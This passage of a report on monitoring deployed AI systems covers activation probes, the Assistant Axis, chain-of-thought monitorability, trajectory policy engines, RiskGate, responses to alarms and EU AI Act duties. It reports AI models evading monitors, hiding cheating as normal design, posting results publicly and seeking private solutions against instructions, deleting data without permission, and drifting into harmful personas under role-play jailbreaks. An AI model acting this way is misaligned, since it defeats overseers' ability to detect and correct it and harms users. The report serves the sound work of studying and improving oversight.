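When a new threshold is not enough, the owner has to retrain the probe. Training starts from random weights, so results vary between runs. Google DeepMind therefore trained each design 100 times and kept the version that did best on validation data, which reduced the error by an average of 0.8 percentage points. Choosing a better design helped more. A typical run of the best design had an error of 2.5 per cent, compared with 6.4 per cent for a typical linear probe.

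A provider knows when it has updated its own model and can schedule the recheck. It may be less prepared for smaller changes that also alter the activations, such as a host's switch to a coarser numerical format.

### From single traits to the Assistant Axis

Probes like these need labelled examples of the behaviour in question. Persona vectors, a method that Anthropic published in 2025, start from a description of a trait in ordinary words, such as "sycophantic". As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, software uses the description to produce two groups of responses, one that shows the trait and one that does not. The vector is the difference between the groups' average activations:

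*v* = average with the trait − average without it

A provider can monitor a conversation by measuring how far the model's activations point along *v*. It can also steer the model by adding a multiple of *v* to the activations to strengthen the trait, or subtracting one to weaken it. The method can also detect shifts in character caused by fine-tuning. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before it released the flattering version of GPT-4o, and comparing the old and new weights in this way could have served as one.

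Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, extended the idea from single traits to a model's overall character. They had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as consultant, trickster and ghost. They also recorded answers from the models' default character, the helpful assistant. They then subtracted the average activations for the roles from those for the default character and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A high value on the axis means the model is close to its default character, and a low value means its activations resemble those of other characters.

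The researchers then looked for conversations in which a model left its default character without anyone trying to make it. Three other language models played the users in 100 conversations on each subject, each up to 15 turns long. Values stayed in the normal range when the subject was coding or writing. They fell much lower in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI, for all three models tested and all three simulated users. The value was most likely to fall when users pressed the model to reflect on itself, demanded that it describe its experiences, asked for writing in a particular voice or disclosed emotional distress. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept it high.

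The content of the user's latest message explained between 53 and 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the value moved from the previous reply. A model's position therefore seems to depend mostly on what the user has just written, although earlier turns influence what the user writes. The shift can also reverse. In one conversation Qwen played an information broker and gave unethical advice, but several ordinary how-to questions brought it back into the normal range. It then refused to help obtain a fake passport in half of the reruns.

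Models gave harmful answers more often at low values on the axis, and very rarely near the assistant's end. Lu and colleagues created 2,750 opening exchanges that left the model at different points on the axis, and followed each with 440 harmful questions. The correlation between the model's position after the opening and its rate of harmful answers was between 0.39 and 0.52, depending on the model, so position accounted for roughly 15 to 27 per cent of the variation in that rate. The particular character also mattered, since a demon gave harmful answers more often than an angel that was about equally far from the assistant.

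### Limiting the activations

Lu and colleagues also tried to hold the models near their default character by setting a minimum value, τ, on the axis. If *h* is the list of activations at a layer and *v* is the axis, scaled to length one, then

new *h* = *h* − *v* × min(*h*·*v* − τ, 0)

Here *h*·*v* is the current position on the axis. If the minimum is 5 and the position is 3, the formula adds 2*v*, which raises the position to 5. It leaves a position of 7 unchanged. The researchers applied this "activation capping" to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

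The best capping settings cut harmful answers to 1,100 jailbreak prompts by nearly 60 per cent, with no overall loss on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The prompts told the model to play a character likely to comply. Without capping, they succeeded 65 to 88 per cent of the time across the three models, so a 60 per cent cut would still leave about a quarter to a third of the answers harmful.

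The evidence that capping helps with unprompted drift is weaker, because it comes from a few replayed conversations. In one, Llama without capping endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping and the same user messages, it recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people. The users were simulated or played by researchers, and none of the three models was among the most capable of its time or used a chain of thought. The minimum was also close to the average value for ordinary assistant replies, so capping probably alters many acceptable replies.

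A refund conversation is mostly a practical request, so the retailer might see little drift along this axis. The axis is also a poor guide to whether the assistant follows the refund policy, since an assistant can remain fully in character while granting a refund after forty days, which the policy forbids.

### Reading the chain of thought

A chain of thought is ordinary text, so another language model can check it without a specially trained probe. In the case of the headphones, the assistant might have noted in its reasoning that the order was five weeks old but that an employee had once made an exception for her. A monitor that read this before the reply was sent could have raised an alarm. The reasoning would also have shown that the stored note was a likely reason for the refund promise, which a count of such promises cannot show.

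Monitoring a model's chain of thought works only if the model writes down the reasoning that matters in a form the monitor can follow. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) splits this condition into legibility, whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage, whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. Several leading models scored high on both in October 2025. The paper measured how the models reasoned by default and recommended separate tests for models that try to avoid detection.

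A model may write out its reasoning because it cannot solve the task otherwise, or merely because it tends to. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, criticises existing tests for not distinguishing between the two. Comparing a delivery date with the retailer's thirty-day limit is easy, and a capable model can probably do it without writing anything. Its chain of thought may therefore be least informative about the violations the retailer wants to find.

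### OpenAI's tests of monitorability

OpenAI measures monitorability with a set of tests that Guan and colleagues introduced in December 2025. One model performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which researchers add a hint and the monitor has to say whether the hint influenced the answer. In other tests, the monitor has to identify the steps the model took to reach a solution, or say whether the model's program cheats on the assignment.

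The score combines the detection rate *D* with the false-positive rate *F*. In its basic form it is

score = *D* × (1 − *F*)

A monitor that catches 90 per cent of cases and wrongly flags 20 per cent of the others scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero. OpenAI repeats the tests with monitors that see only the chain of thought, only the actions and outputs, or everything.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that read only the chain of thought and monitors that saw everything both did worse on Astra at most lengths of reasoning. Monitors that saw only actions and outputs did better. In two sets of tests this gain was real, because Astra's final answers acknowledged the researchers' hints more often, but some of the other gains came from flaws in the tests.

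Most of the decline came from shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared chains of similar length, much of the gap closed among longer chains. Some problems remained. On coding tasks that a model could complete only by cheating, Astra tended to describe the workaround as normal program design, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly described it as bypassing a constraint.

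OpenAI also tests controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about the form or content of its reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. High controllability is a warning sign because a model that can shape its reasoning at will could also leave out what a monitor needs. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported low controllability across leading models. That no longer holds for Astra, which followed the instructions in 60.9 per cent of cases for chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5.

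In its own tests, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a rise in controllability from 48 to 93 per cent. It also found that GPT-5.6 Sol, without writing any reasoning, had a 50 per cent chance of solving mathematics problems that would take a person 3.6 minutes. For Astra, the figure was 30.9 minutes, although some of the problems may have been in its training data. Astra's written reasoning was usually understandable but more compressed, with more phrases of unclear meaning. AISI did not test whether Astra evades monitors.

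When instructed to avoid detection in OpenAI's tests, Astra evaded monitors more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. thezvi relays that its successor was better still in some tests of chain-of-thought monitoring (*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

### Why monitorability is falling

OpenAI has not fully explained why Astra's controllability increased during reinforcement learning. The company is fairly confident that it did not apply significant direct pressure by grading the chains of thought. It is also confident that changes in the model's architecture do not explain the increase.

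Architecture may still affect what a model can do without writing anything down. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses looped transformers, which run the internal state through the same layers repeatedly and so allow more calculation between written tokens. Several safety experts told Fortune their main concern was that this precedent might lead other companies to take the technique further, until nobody could read their models' reasoning.

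In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and a team at OpenAI (November 2026) link the trend to general progress. Better text prediction in pretraining and some architecture changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written data could increase controllability. Both abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but the team expects more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

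A model can be harder to monitor without behaving worse, and OpenAI reports that Astra behaves better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations based on 54,218 real coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses for serious misbehaviour and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. As with the retailer's log, some of this difference may only reflect a lower detection rate. For that to explain the whole difference, the monitor's detection rate for Astra would have to be less than half its rate for GPT-5.6 Sol. That seems unlikely, because many of the serious cases, such as deleting stored data without permission, are visible in the model's actions.

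Deployers face a further obstacle because OpenAI's customer interface supplies summaries of the reasoning. In AISI's long simulated cyber tasks, up to 80 per cent of these summaries were missing. A retailer that built its monitor on the summaries could lose them in the longest conversations, where it probably needs them most.

OpenAI is looking into activation monitoring as one alternative. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of its internal monitoring system. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the company set the probes to catch as much as possible and accepts false alarms in return. OpenAI also reviews a random 5 per cent of the activity the probes let through to estimate how much they miss. Its main reinforcement learning runs and internal coding traffic skip the probes and go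 directly to a language model for review.

### Testing for causes

A probe's score shows that a text resembles the labelled violations in some way, but the resemblance may have little to do with the violation. If most of the retailer's labelled violations came from conversations with angry customers, training might find a direction that represents anger. The probe would do well on test data from the same months, but it would flag correct refusals to angry customers and miss a prohibited offer made cheerfully to a polite one. The retailer can check for this with pairs of examples that differ only in whether the reply breaks the policy.

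Steering provides stronger evidence because researchers change the activations and measure the result. When Lu and colleagues pushed models towards the assistant's end of the axis, the models gave harmful answers to jailbreak prompts less often. When they pushed the other way, the models more readily claimed to be someone else. The direction therefore influences behaviour. This does not prove that a low value caused a particular bad reply, since strong steering can put a model into states that ordinary conversations never produce. At extreme settings, some models began to write mystical prose.

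Written reasoning can mislead in a similar way. In one set of health questions, OpenAI added a cue that shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain of thought seemed independent of the cue. Only a comparison of answers with and without the cue revealed its influence, so a monitor reading a single chain of thought could easily have missed it. Internal signals may also become less reliable when developers train a model against them. Neither a probe nor a chain of thought can reveal an error in the outside world, such as a mistyped delivery date, that leaves the model's own record unchanged.

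The retailer can run this kind of comparison without access to the model's internals. It can submit the same refund case a few hundred times with the employee's note and a few hundred times without it to learn whether the note affects the decision, even if the assistant's reasoning never mentions it.

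## Monitoring whole trajectories and acting on an alarm

Steps that are each permitted can together break a policy, as the three goodwill credits did. Their order can also matter, especially when an agent chooses its own steps and takes hundreds of them in one task.

Suppose the refund assistant is investigating a missing parcel. It is allowed to read customer records, including notes on suspected fraud, and to write to the courier. Under the retailer's policy, nothing from the fraud notes may reach an outside company.

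| Step | Action | Verdict on the step alone | Verdict with the earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up the order | Allow | Allow |
| 2 | Read the fraud notes | Allow | Allow |
| 3 | Write a summary of the case | Allow | Allow |
| 4 | Email the summary to the courier | Allow | Stop and check for material from the notes |

The same actions would have been harmless if the assistant had written to the courier before it opened the fraud notes. A permission check that receives only the proposed email cannot detect which action came first. A content filter might catch a copied card number, but it would probably pass "please confirm that this customer really received nothing", which hints at the suspicion of fraud.

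### Policies that depend on the path

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose checking each action against the steps that came before it. They write a policy as a function:

π(*A*, *P*, *s*\*, Σ) = probability that the next action breaks the policy

*A* identifies the agent and its registered purpose. *P* is the path so far, with the type, input and output of each completed step, and *s*\* is the action the agent proposes to take next. Σ holds facts about the organisation's other agents. These facts matter when one agent reads the fraud notes and asks another to write to the courier, because neither agent's path contains the whole sequence. The function has to be deterministic so that an auditor with the same four inputs can reproduce the decision.

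One of their example policies would suit the missing-parcel case. The organisation gives each data source a sensitivity level. If the next action sends data outside, the policy returns a score equal to the highest level the agent has read so far divided by the maximum possible level. Otherwise it returns zero. If order records have a level of 2 out of 10 and fraud notes a level of 8, the email to the courier scores 0.2 before the assistant reads the notes and 0.8 afterwards. The policy engine, which is the software that applies the policies, needs to store only the highest level so far, so it doesn't have to reread the path at every step. This extends Schneider's two-state mechanism, which stopped a program from sending messages after it had read a file. The policy is crude, because an email that contained nothing from the notes would still score 0.8.

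The engine combines the scores of all policies into one:

*v* = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)(1 − π₃)…

If a second policy returned 0.1 for the email, the combined score would be 1 − 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.82. The organisation chooses which scores let an action pass, which pause the agent and which end the task. During a pause, the engine can add a reminder to the agent's context or ask a person to approve the action. Any approval becomes part of the path, so policies can take it into account when scoring later actions.

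The engine can prevent a violation only if every action passes through it first. A retailer that rented a complete agent service might receive only the logs, which would let it detect violations afterwards but not stop them.

Kaptein and colleagues want organisations to get as much useful work as possible from their agents while keeping expected violations within a risk budget. An engine that blocked everything would meet any budget but get no work done. But their measure of violations uses only the score at the last step of each task. Under the sensitivity policy, an assistant that emailed the fraud notes and then updated an order record would finish with a score of zero, so the email would not count. The highest score at any step would be a better measure.

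### Problems the framework leaves open

The paper reports no experiments. Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, which makes a policy engine, and they acknowledge that its scores currently indicate how serious a concern is, not how probable a violation is. They call this lack of calibration the central open problem. A score of 0.7 should mean that 70 per cent of actions with that score are violations, but checking this requires more human-labelled paths than currently exist.

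The combined score can also be high when no single policy gives much cause for concern. If 20 policies each return 0.05, the combined score is 0.64. The formula is exact only if the policies are independent, and two policies that react to the same fact would count it twice.

Kaptein and colleagues also list drift as a problem. Suppose the assistant used to open the fraud notes in one case out of 20 and now opens them in half. If each reading is within policy, no step raises an alarm. They suggest tracking the scores across many tasks, which requires a baseline and a decision about how much change matters. Their evidence that such drift occurs is Rath's simulation. Tracking would also miss any drift that the policies do not score. For example, the sensitivity policy returns zero for every reading of the notes, however often the assistant opens them.

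The framework has other gaps. An agent may write a script and run it as a single step, which hides everything the script does from the engine unless the software splits it into smaller steps. When one agent delegates to another, someone has to decide how much of the second agent's path should count against the first. The guarantees also fail if an agent can act outside the engine or plan its steps around the scores. The framework also does not specify which tasks to stop when the organisation has used up its risk budget.

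### OpenAI's long-running model

A company that monitors its own agents can find sequences of actions that its tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model's persistence led to unwanted behaviour that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying.

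In one case, the model had instructions to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the benchmark asked for submissions on the public site GitHub, and the model published its results there. In another case, it tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately. OpenAI concluded that steps that each look acceptable can together lead to an outcome nobody would have approved.

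The company paused access to the model and turned the incidents into new evaluations. It had found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it trained the model to retain them. It also made long sessions easier for users to inspect and added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it develops. If the monitor detects signs that the model is circumventing a user's constraint or a safety boundary, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

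To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low-severity. It published no detection rate, false-positive rate or number of cases. The replays could also differ from the original runs, because the model's choices are partly random and OpenAI could not reconstruct every environment exactly. OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to these incidents, so the replays provide little evidence about how well they would catch new kinds of failure.

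Some of the severity ratings may also reflect luck. One of the misses was a command that would have ended every process the model could end on a machine, but it timed out before it ran. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. That is encouraging, but the company could report only circumvention it had noticed.

OpenAI made the first version of the safeguards deliberately conservative and has since tuned them to interrupt users less. False alarms add up over long tasks. A monitor with an independent 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm at each of 200 steps would interrupt about 18 per cent of harmless sessions.

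### RiskGate, a design that tightens its own limits

OpenAI's monitor examines one session at a time, whereas drift may become apparent only across many. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, describe RiskGate, a design that checks both individual sequences and longer-term behaviour. Its central rule allows an action only if

*S* ≥ *U* + *SB* + *RG* + ε

*S* is the agent's estimated capacity to act correctly, which RiskGate bases mainly on how normal the action is for that agent. The next three terms estimate risk that a single action does not reveal, and ε is a safety margin.

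*U* (uncertainty) covers drift, which RiskGate measures by comparing recent transaction outcomes and tool calls with a baseline using Kullback–Leibler divergence. *SB* (structural bias) compares how often the system blocks different groups of customers. *RG* (reality gap) covers sequences that have a different meaning from their individual parts. RiskGate finds these sequences by matching them against known patterns.

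Marín and Chaudhary call the rule a design principle, and RiskGate does not apply it literally. It runs separate checks and blocks an action if any of them fails, and no later check in the same evaluation can reverse the block. Adding the rule's terms would need a common scale, because *S* is a probability, *U* is in bits and *SB* is a difference between percentages.

A worked example shows why RiskGate needs more than one check. Someone tries to make five transfers of $4,800 to the same destination, each just below the $5,000 at which a second person must approve. After four transfers, the divergence in tool calls is 0.00184 bits, far below the alarm level of 0.085, and RiskGate's overall health score, which runs from −1 to 1, stays at about 0.91. A pattern rule blocks the fifth transfer, after $19,200 has gone. The rule covers three or more transfers to one destination that are each below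 the limit but together exceed it. Taken literally, its conditions are already met at the third transfer, when only $9,600 has gone.

### Late warnings and a one-way control

RiskGate also predicts when the agent will leave its safe range, by extending the recent trend of the health score to zero. The score is a weighted average of three margins, so two healthy margins can hide a failing one. In Marín and Chaudhary's second example, a system gradually blocks more applicants from a minority group. After 300 operations, RiskGate predicts that the system will leave its safe range in another 1,219, but it would cross the fairness limit in about 181. They call this prediction conservative because it gives an upper bound on the time left, but a warning based on an upper bound can come too late. RiskGate acts at operation 300 only because the system has exceeded a separate target for differences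 between groups.

A component called the Autopilot responds to such signals by tightening thresholds. It can never loosen them, so an attacker cannot trick it into lowering its defences. If it reaches the tightest permitted setting and the agent is still at the edge of its safe range, it stops the agent. Marín and Chaudhary prove that the Autopilot always has a permissible action available. They acknowledge that this result is weak because stopping is always permissible. The proof does not guarantee that the agent can stay in service.

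Tightening can itself make the agent look worse. RiskGate measures the margin for drift as

margin = (threshold − divergence) / threshold

With a divergence of 0.04 and a threshold of 0.08, the margin is 0.5. If the Autopilot lowers the threshold to 0.05, the margin falls to 0.2, even though the agent has not changed. This fall can then prompt further tightening. Marín and Chaudhary recognise that their trend estimate cannot distinguish this effect from real drift. They regard the resulting pessimism as safe, but it is safe only in that it leads towards a stop.

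False alarms can disable a useful system in the same way. Suppose the retailer cuts its limit on automatic refunds by a tenth after each alarm and never raises it. With one false alarm a month, a limit of £100 falls to about £28 in a year. In RiskGate, either a person must correct such over-restriction, or a separate learning component must do so slowly by choosing different thresholds.

### Do the penalties make RiskGate conservative?

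The rewards for that learning component penalise a wrongful block (a false positive, −2) twice as heavily as a missed violation (a false negative, −1). Marín and Chaudhary say that they would rather accept some false alarms than miss violations, and cite these penalties as reflecting that preference, but they discourage false alarms more than missed violations. The full set of rewards is as follows.

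| | Block | Allow |
|---|---|---|
| The action is a violation | +1.5 | −1 |
| The action is acceptable | −2 | +0.5 |

If *p* is the probability of a violation, blocking has the higher expected reward when

1.5*p* − 2(1 − *p*) > −*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*)

which simplifies to *p* > 0.5. The full set is therefore neutral, because either mistake costs 2.5 points compared with the right decision. If only the two penalties counted, the learner would block an action only when a violation was more than two-thirds likely. A system that treated a miss as ten times as costly as a wrongful block, and gave no reward for correct decisions, would block at about 9 per cent.

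The difference is large when violations are rare. The retailer's filter blocks about 95 violations and 1,000 acceptable replies a month. Under RiskGate's rewards, blocking those 1,095 replies would earn −1,857.5 points and letting them all through would earn +405, so a learner that could switch the filter off would do so.

In the fairness example, part of the Autopilot's response is to further increase the penalty for false positives relative to misses. This might reduce the gap between groups, but it pushes the learner towards blocking less, which fits poorly with a rule that controls may only tighten.

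Marín and Chaudhary say they have not evaluated RiskGate quantitatively. Both of their examples work through the equations with assumed numbers. They also compared the design with eleven documented agent failures and rated its coverage as high for two, partial for eight and low for one. RiskGate is useful as a list of things to monitor, but it provides no evidence of how many violations such a system would catch or how often it would stop a healthy agent.

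### Responses to an alarm

An alarm prevents harm only if a person or software acts on it. Mirto and colleagues distinguish intervention, which limits harm immediately, from recovery, which restores a safe and valid state. In their view, nobody has yet solved the problem of which drift signals should trigger which response. The table compares the main options for the refund assistant.

| Response | What it needs | Main cost |
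|---|---|---|
| Closer review | People with enough time and information | Delay, and less attention as cases accumulate |
| Fewer permissions | Tools that the retailer can switch off separately | Some legitimate tasks fail |
| Reset of context or memory | A clean copy, and a decision on what to keep | Lost instructions and customer history |
| Rollback | An earlier version that is still available | Lost improvements and repairs |
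| Simpler controller | A tested substitute and a rule for switching | Fewer cases handled automatically |
| Shutdown | A safe point at which to stop | No service |

Closer review works best when it covers a small, well-chosen group of cases. If the retailer sent all 10,000 monthly replies about late orders to employees, reviewing them at two minutes each would take about 11 hours a day. The retailer also has to decide what happens when no employee responds. Holding the refund until someone does is cautious, but the customer may wait all weekend.

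Removing the payment tool would immediately prevent the assistant from paying wrong refunds, while leaving it able to look up orders and draft replies. It could still promise money in those replies, so the retailer would also have to hold or check them. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a restriction can push an agent onto a path that nobody anticipated. For instance, an assistant without a payment tool might start offering vouchers, so the retailer should keep monitoring its behaviour after the restriction.

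A reset clears material that has built up during use, such as a misleading note or forty messages of pleading. It can also remove a limit the customer set early in the conversation, such as "don't cancel my other order". The retailer can reduce this risk by copying the original instructions into the new session. It should save the old context before the reset, because that context may be the only evidence of what went wrong. A reset will not help if the provider has changed the weights.

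Rollback replaces the current weights, prompt or software with an earlier version. The filter's old test results may then apply again, if the inputs and policy have not changed. A retailer can restore its own prompt in minutes, but it can return to an older model only while the provider still offers it. Even OpenAI needed about a day to restore the earlier version of GPT-4o.

Restoring the software does not undo what the system has already done. When OpenAI's long-running model published its results on GitHub, OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

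### Falling back to a simpler controller

Engineers of aircraft and industrial plants face a similar problem when a complex controller performs well but nobody can fully verify it. The Simplex architecture, which Mirto and colleagues trace to work by Sha in 2001, pairs such a controller with a simpler, verified one. A switching condition determines when the simpler controller takes over.

The refund assistant's substitute could be an ordinary program that pays refunds for undelivered or faulty goods within thirty days and passes everything else to an employee. It would interpret fewer requests than the language model, but programmers could test its payment rules thoroughly. The assistant could provide normal service until a monitor raised an alarm, and the program would then take over.

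The switch has to happen while the simpler controller can still take over the task safely. If the assistant has issued a refund but not yet recorded it, a controller that starts from the order record would find no refund and might issue another. The retailer therefore has to test handovers from half-finished tasks as well as the simpler controller itself. It also needs a switching condition that does not depend on the faulty part. If the condition relied on the assistant's own report that it was working properly, a change in the assistant's behaviour could prevent the switch.

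Simplex suits language agents less well than machines with a few measurable states. A verified controller can keep an aircraft within known limits of speed and angle, but an acceptable conversation has no equally simple limits. Mirto and colleagues note that verified fallback logic does not by itself cover an agent's history or its actions through natural language. A fallback is easiest to justify for a narrow action such as a payment, where a fixed rule can express most of the policy.

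### When stopping is costly

Whether a shutdown is safe depends on the point at which the system stops. The refund assistant can usually stop after it finishes a payment and records it, though this leaves a queue of unanswered customers. A robot carrying something heavy, or a system that adjusts a patient's treatment, may need to reach a safe state or hand over to a person first.

A failure of the monitor can also cause a shutdown. Kaptein and colleagues recommend that agents stop if the policy engine fails, at least where regulations require guarantees. An engine that works 99.9 per cent of the time would then stop the retailer's assistant for about 43 minutes a month. If the assistant kept running during those minutes, about 1,000 replies a month would go out unchecked. The retailer might reasonably stop payments during an outage but still let the assistant answer questions about opening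 hours.

A simulation gives some idea of how much restrictions reduce task completion. *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) compared four planners for household robots in 125 scenarios. One planner checked permissions, monitored drift and software updates, limited its attempts at recovery and obeyed human overrides. It completed 69.6 per cent of the tasks, while the other three completed between 88 and 89.6 per cent.

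In the 25 scenarios about restricted actions, the governed planner never used a forbidden capability and completed 84 per cent of the tasks. The other planners completed every task, but two of them used forbidden capabilities in about a third of their actions. The difference in completion rates was largest in the 25 scenarios in which a person intervened, where the governed planner completed 52 per cent of the tasks and the others between 92 and 100 per cent. Part of this difference hardly counts against the governed planner, because two of the others ignored every intervention, and some of the interventions were orders to stop.

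The researchers wrote both the scenarios and the governed planner, and about a fifth of the scenarios contained a conflict or fault that ruled out a perfect result. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of what a refund assistant would lose. The comparison does show that the number of completed tasks is a poor measure of what a system loses unless someone separates the tasks that should have been completed from those that should not. Qin and colleagues also warn against rewarding a system that refuses everything.

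### When nobody knows the cause

When an alarm goes off, the retailer may not know whether the provider changed the model, a misleading note entered the memory, or customers started asking for something new. Resetting or rolling back the system is then a guess, because each works only for certain causes. Cutting permissions, reviewing more closely, switching to a simpler controller and shutting the system down are more dependable because they limit what the system can do, whatever made it change.

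The fallbacks still have to be independent of the fault. If the warehouse has started recording the wrong delivery dates, a fixed-rule program and an employee who reads only the order record will both approve wrong refunds, but suspending payments would still prevent them.

A sensible first step is therefore to suspend automatic payments and save the logs, prompts, memory and version labels. The assistant can continue to answer other questions while an engineer runs the 200 stored refund cases. If the answers have changed, the engineer can restore one component at a time and run the cases again. Replacing the model, prompt and memory together might end the alarm sooner, but the engineer would not learn which of them had caused it.

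If the stored answers have not changed, the cause may be a new kind of request, a note in a real customer's record or a fault that affects only some servers. The monitor itself may also be the cause, particularly if another language model supplies its scores. Reviewing a sample of recent live replies by hand would help distinguish these possibilities.

The retailer should also set a date for reviewing the restriction and name someone who can lift it. An automatic expiry could restore payments while the fault remained. Without a review date, employees could still be handling every refund long after an engineer had fixed the cause.

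## What law and standards require

Whether a retailer has a legal duty to monitor its assistant depends mainly on what the assistant does. The most detailed rules are in the European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). Its strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems, such as AI for recruitment, education or law enforcement and AI that acts as a safety component in certain products. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sorts common kinds of agent by the laws that apply to them. A customer service agent that looks up orders and pays refunds must make clear that it is AI, and data protection law covers the records it uses. It becomes high-risk if it also takes part in decisions about credit or insurance.

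The refund assistant's filter could therefore lose half its detection rate without putting the retailer in breach of the Act's monitoring rules. The Act would require far more of the same retailer if it used AI to rank job applicants. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) analyses a similar case. CERRE is a think tank on regulation, and members including Apple and Microsoft gave support or input to the series the paper belongs to.

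Under the Act, anyone who develops an AI system and puts it into use under their own name is that system's provider. If the retailer builds a hiring tool on a rented language model, the retailer is the provider of the tool and the AI company is the provider of the model. If the retailer buys the finished tool instead, the vendor is the tool's provider and the retailer is its deployer.

### Duties for high-risk systems

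Before release, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. For a hiring tool, the provider does this without an outside assessor.

Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, including events that help identify new risks or a substantial modification. The Act leaves most of the detail to the provider and sets a general minimum of six months for keeping the logs. Slow drift can take longer than that, so a provider that keeps only six months of logs may lose its original baseline.

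Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, override its outputs and stop it. Nannini and colleagues argue that when an action is irreversible and leaves an unacceptable risk, someone has to be able to intervene beforehand, because reviewing it afterwards is not enough. They also cite the legal scholar Fink's warning that the overseer may become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures that no overseer could realistically prevent. In Anthropic's experiment, people refused only 13.6 per cent of planted dangerous commands, which suggests how easily that could happen. Limits outside the model are more dependable. For example, an assistant with read-only access to an inbox cannot delete emails, regardless of its prompt.

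Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. If the system keeps learning after release, the provider must also reduce the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs. A hiring tool could create such a feedback loop if it learned only from the applicants it shortlisted, because nobody would find out how well the rejected applicants would have done. The retailer has the same problem when it reviews only the replies its filter blocked.

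Article 72 requires the provider to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance for as long as the system is in use. The plan must allow the provider to judge whether the system still complies. But the Act sets no sample size or detection rate, so a provider with a weak plan could count the outputs a filter blocked and never examine those it passed. In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus, an amending law (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026), withdrew the European Commission's power to impose a standard template for these plans. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

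None of these articles requires a provider to use an output filter. The Omnibus comes closer with a new prohibition, which applies from 2 December 2026 and isn't limited to high-risk systems. Providers may not release a system that foreseeably and reproducibly generates child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, unless it has reasonable and adequate safeguards. The law's explanatory text lists output controls, runtime guardrails and content filters among the possible safeguards. It says safeguards should match the state of the art and providers should respond when people observe or report misuse. A filter that was adequate at release could therefore become inadequate later, although the text sets no numerical thresholds.

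### New dates and unfinished standards

The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The monitoring duty in Article 72 is in a different chapter, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules defining those systems start on the same later dates.

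Systems already in use by then are also exempt from the Act unless their design changes significantly after that date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If a company puts a hiring tool into service in November 2027 and never redesigns it, the high-risk rules may never apply to it. Drift caused by new kinds of applicant or accumulated notes would probably not count as a design change, so the tool's behaviour could change greatly without ending the exemption.

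One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request and the EU then formally recognises, is presumed to comply with the law. Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that only the main standard on quality management had completed public consultation. Those on risk management, logging and oversight, robustness and cybersecurity were still working drafts, planned for completion at the end of 2026. International standards fill only part of the gap. A draft ISO guide to human oversight, for example, is based on a system that presents separate outputs to a reviewer, so it does not fit several agents passing work to one another.

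### When a change triggers a new assessment

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. A deployer that makes such a change becomes the system's provider and takes on the provider's duties.

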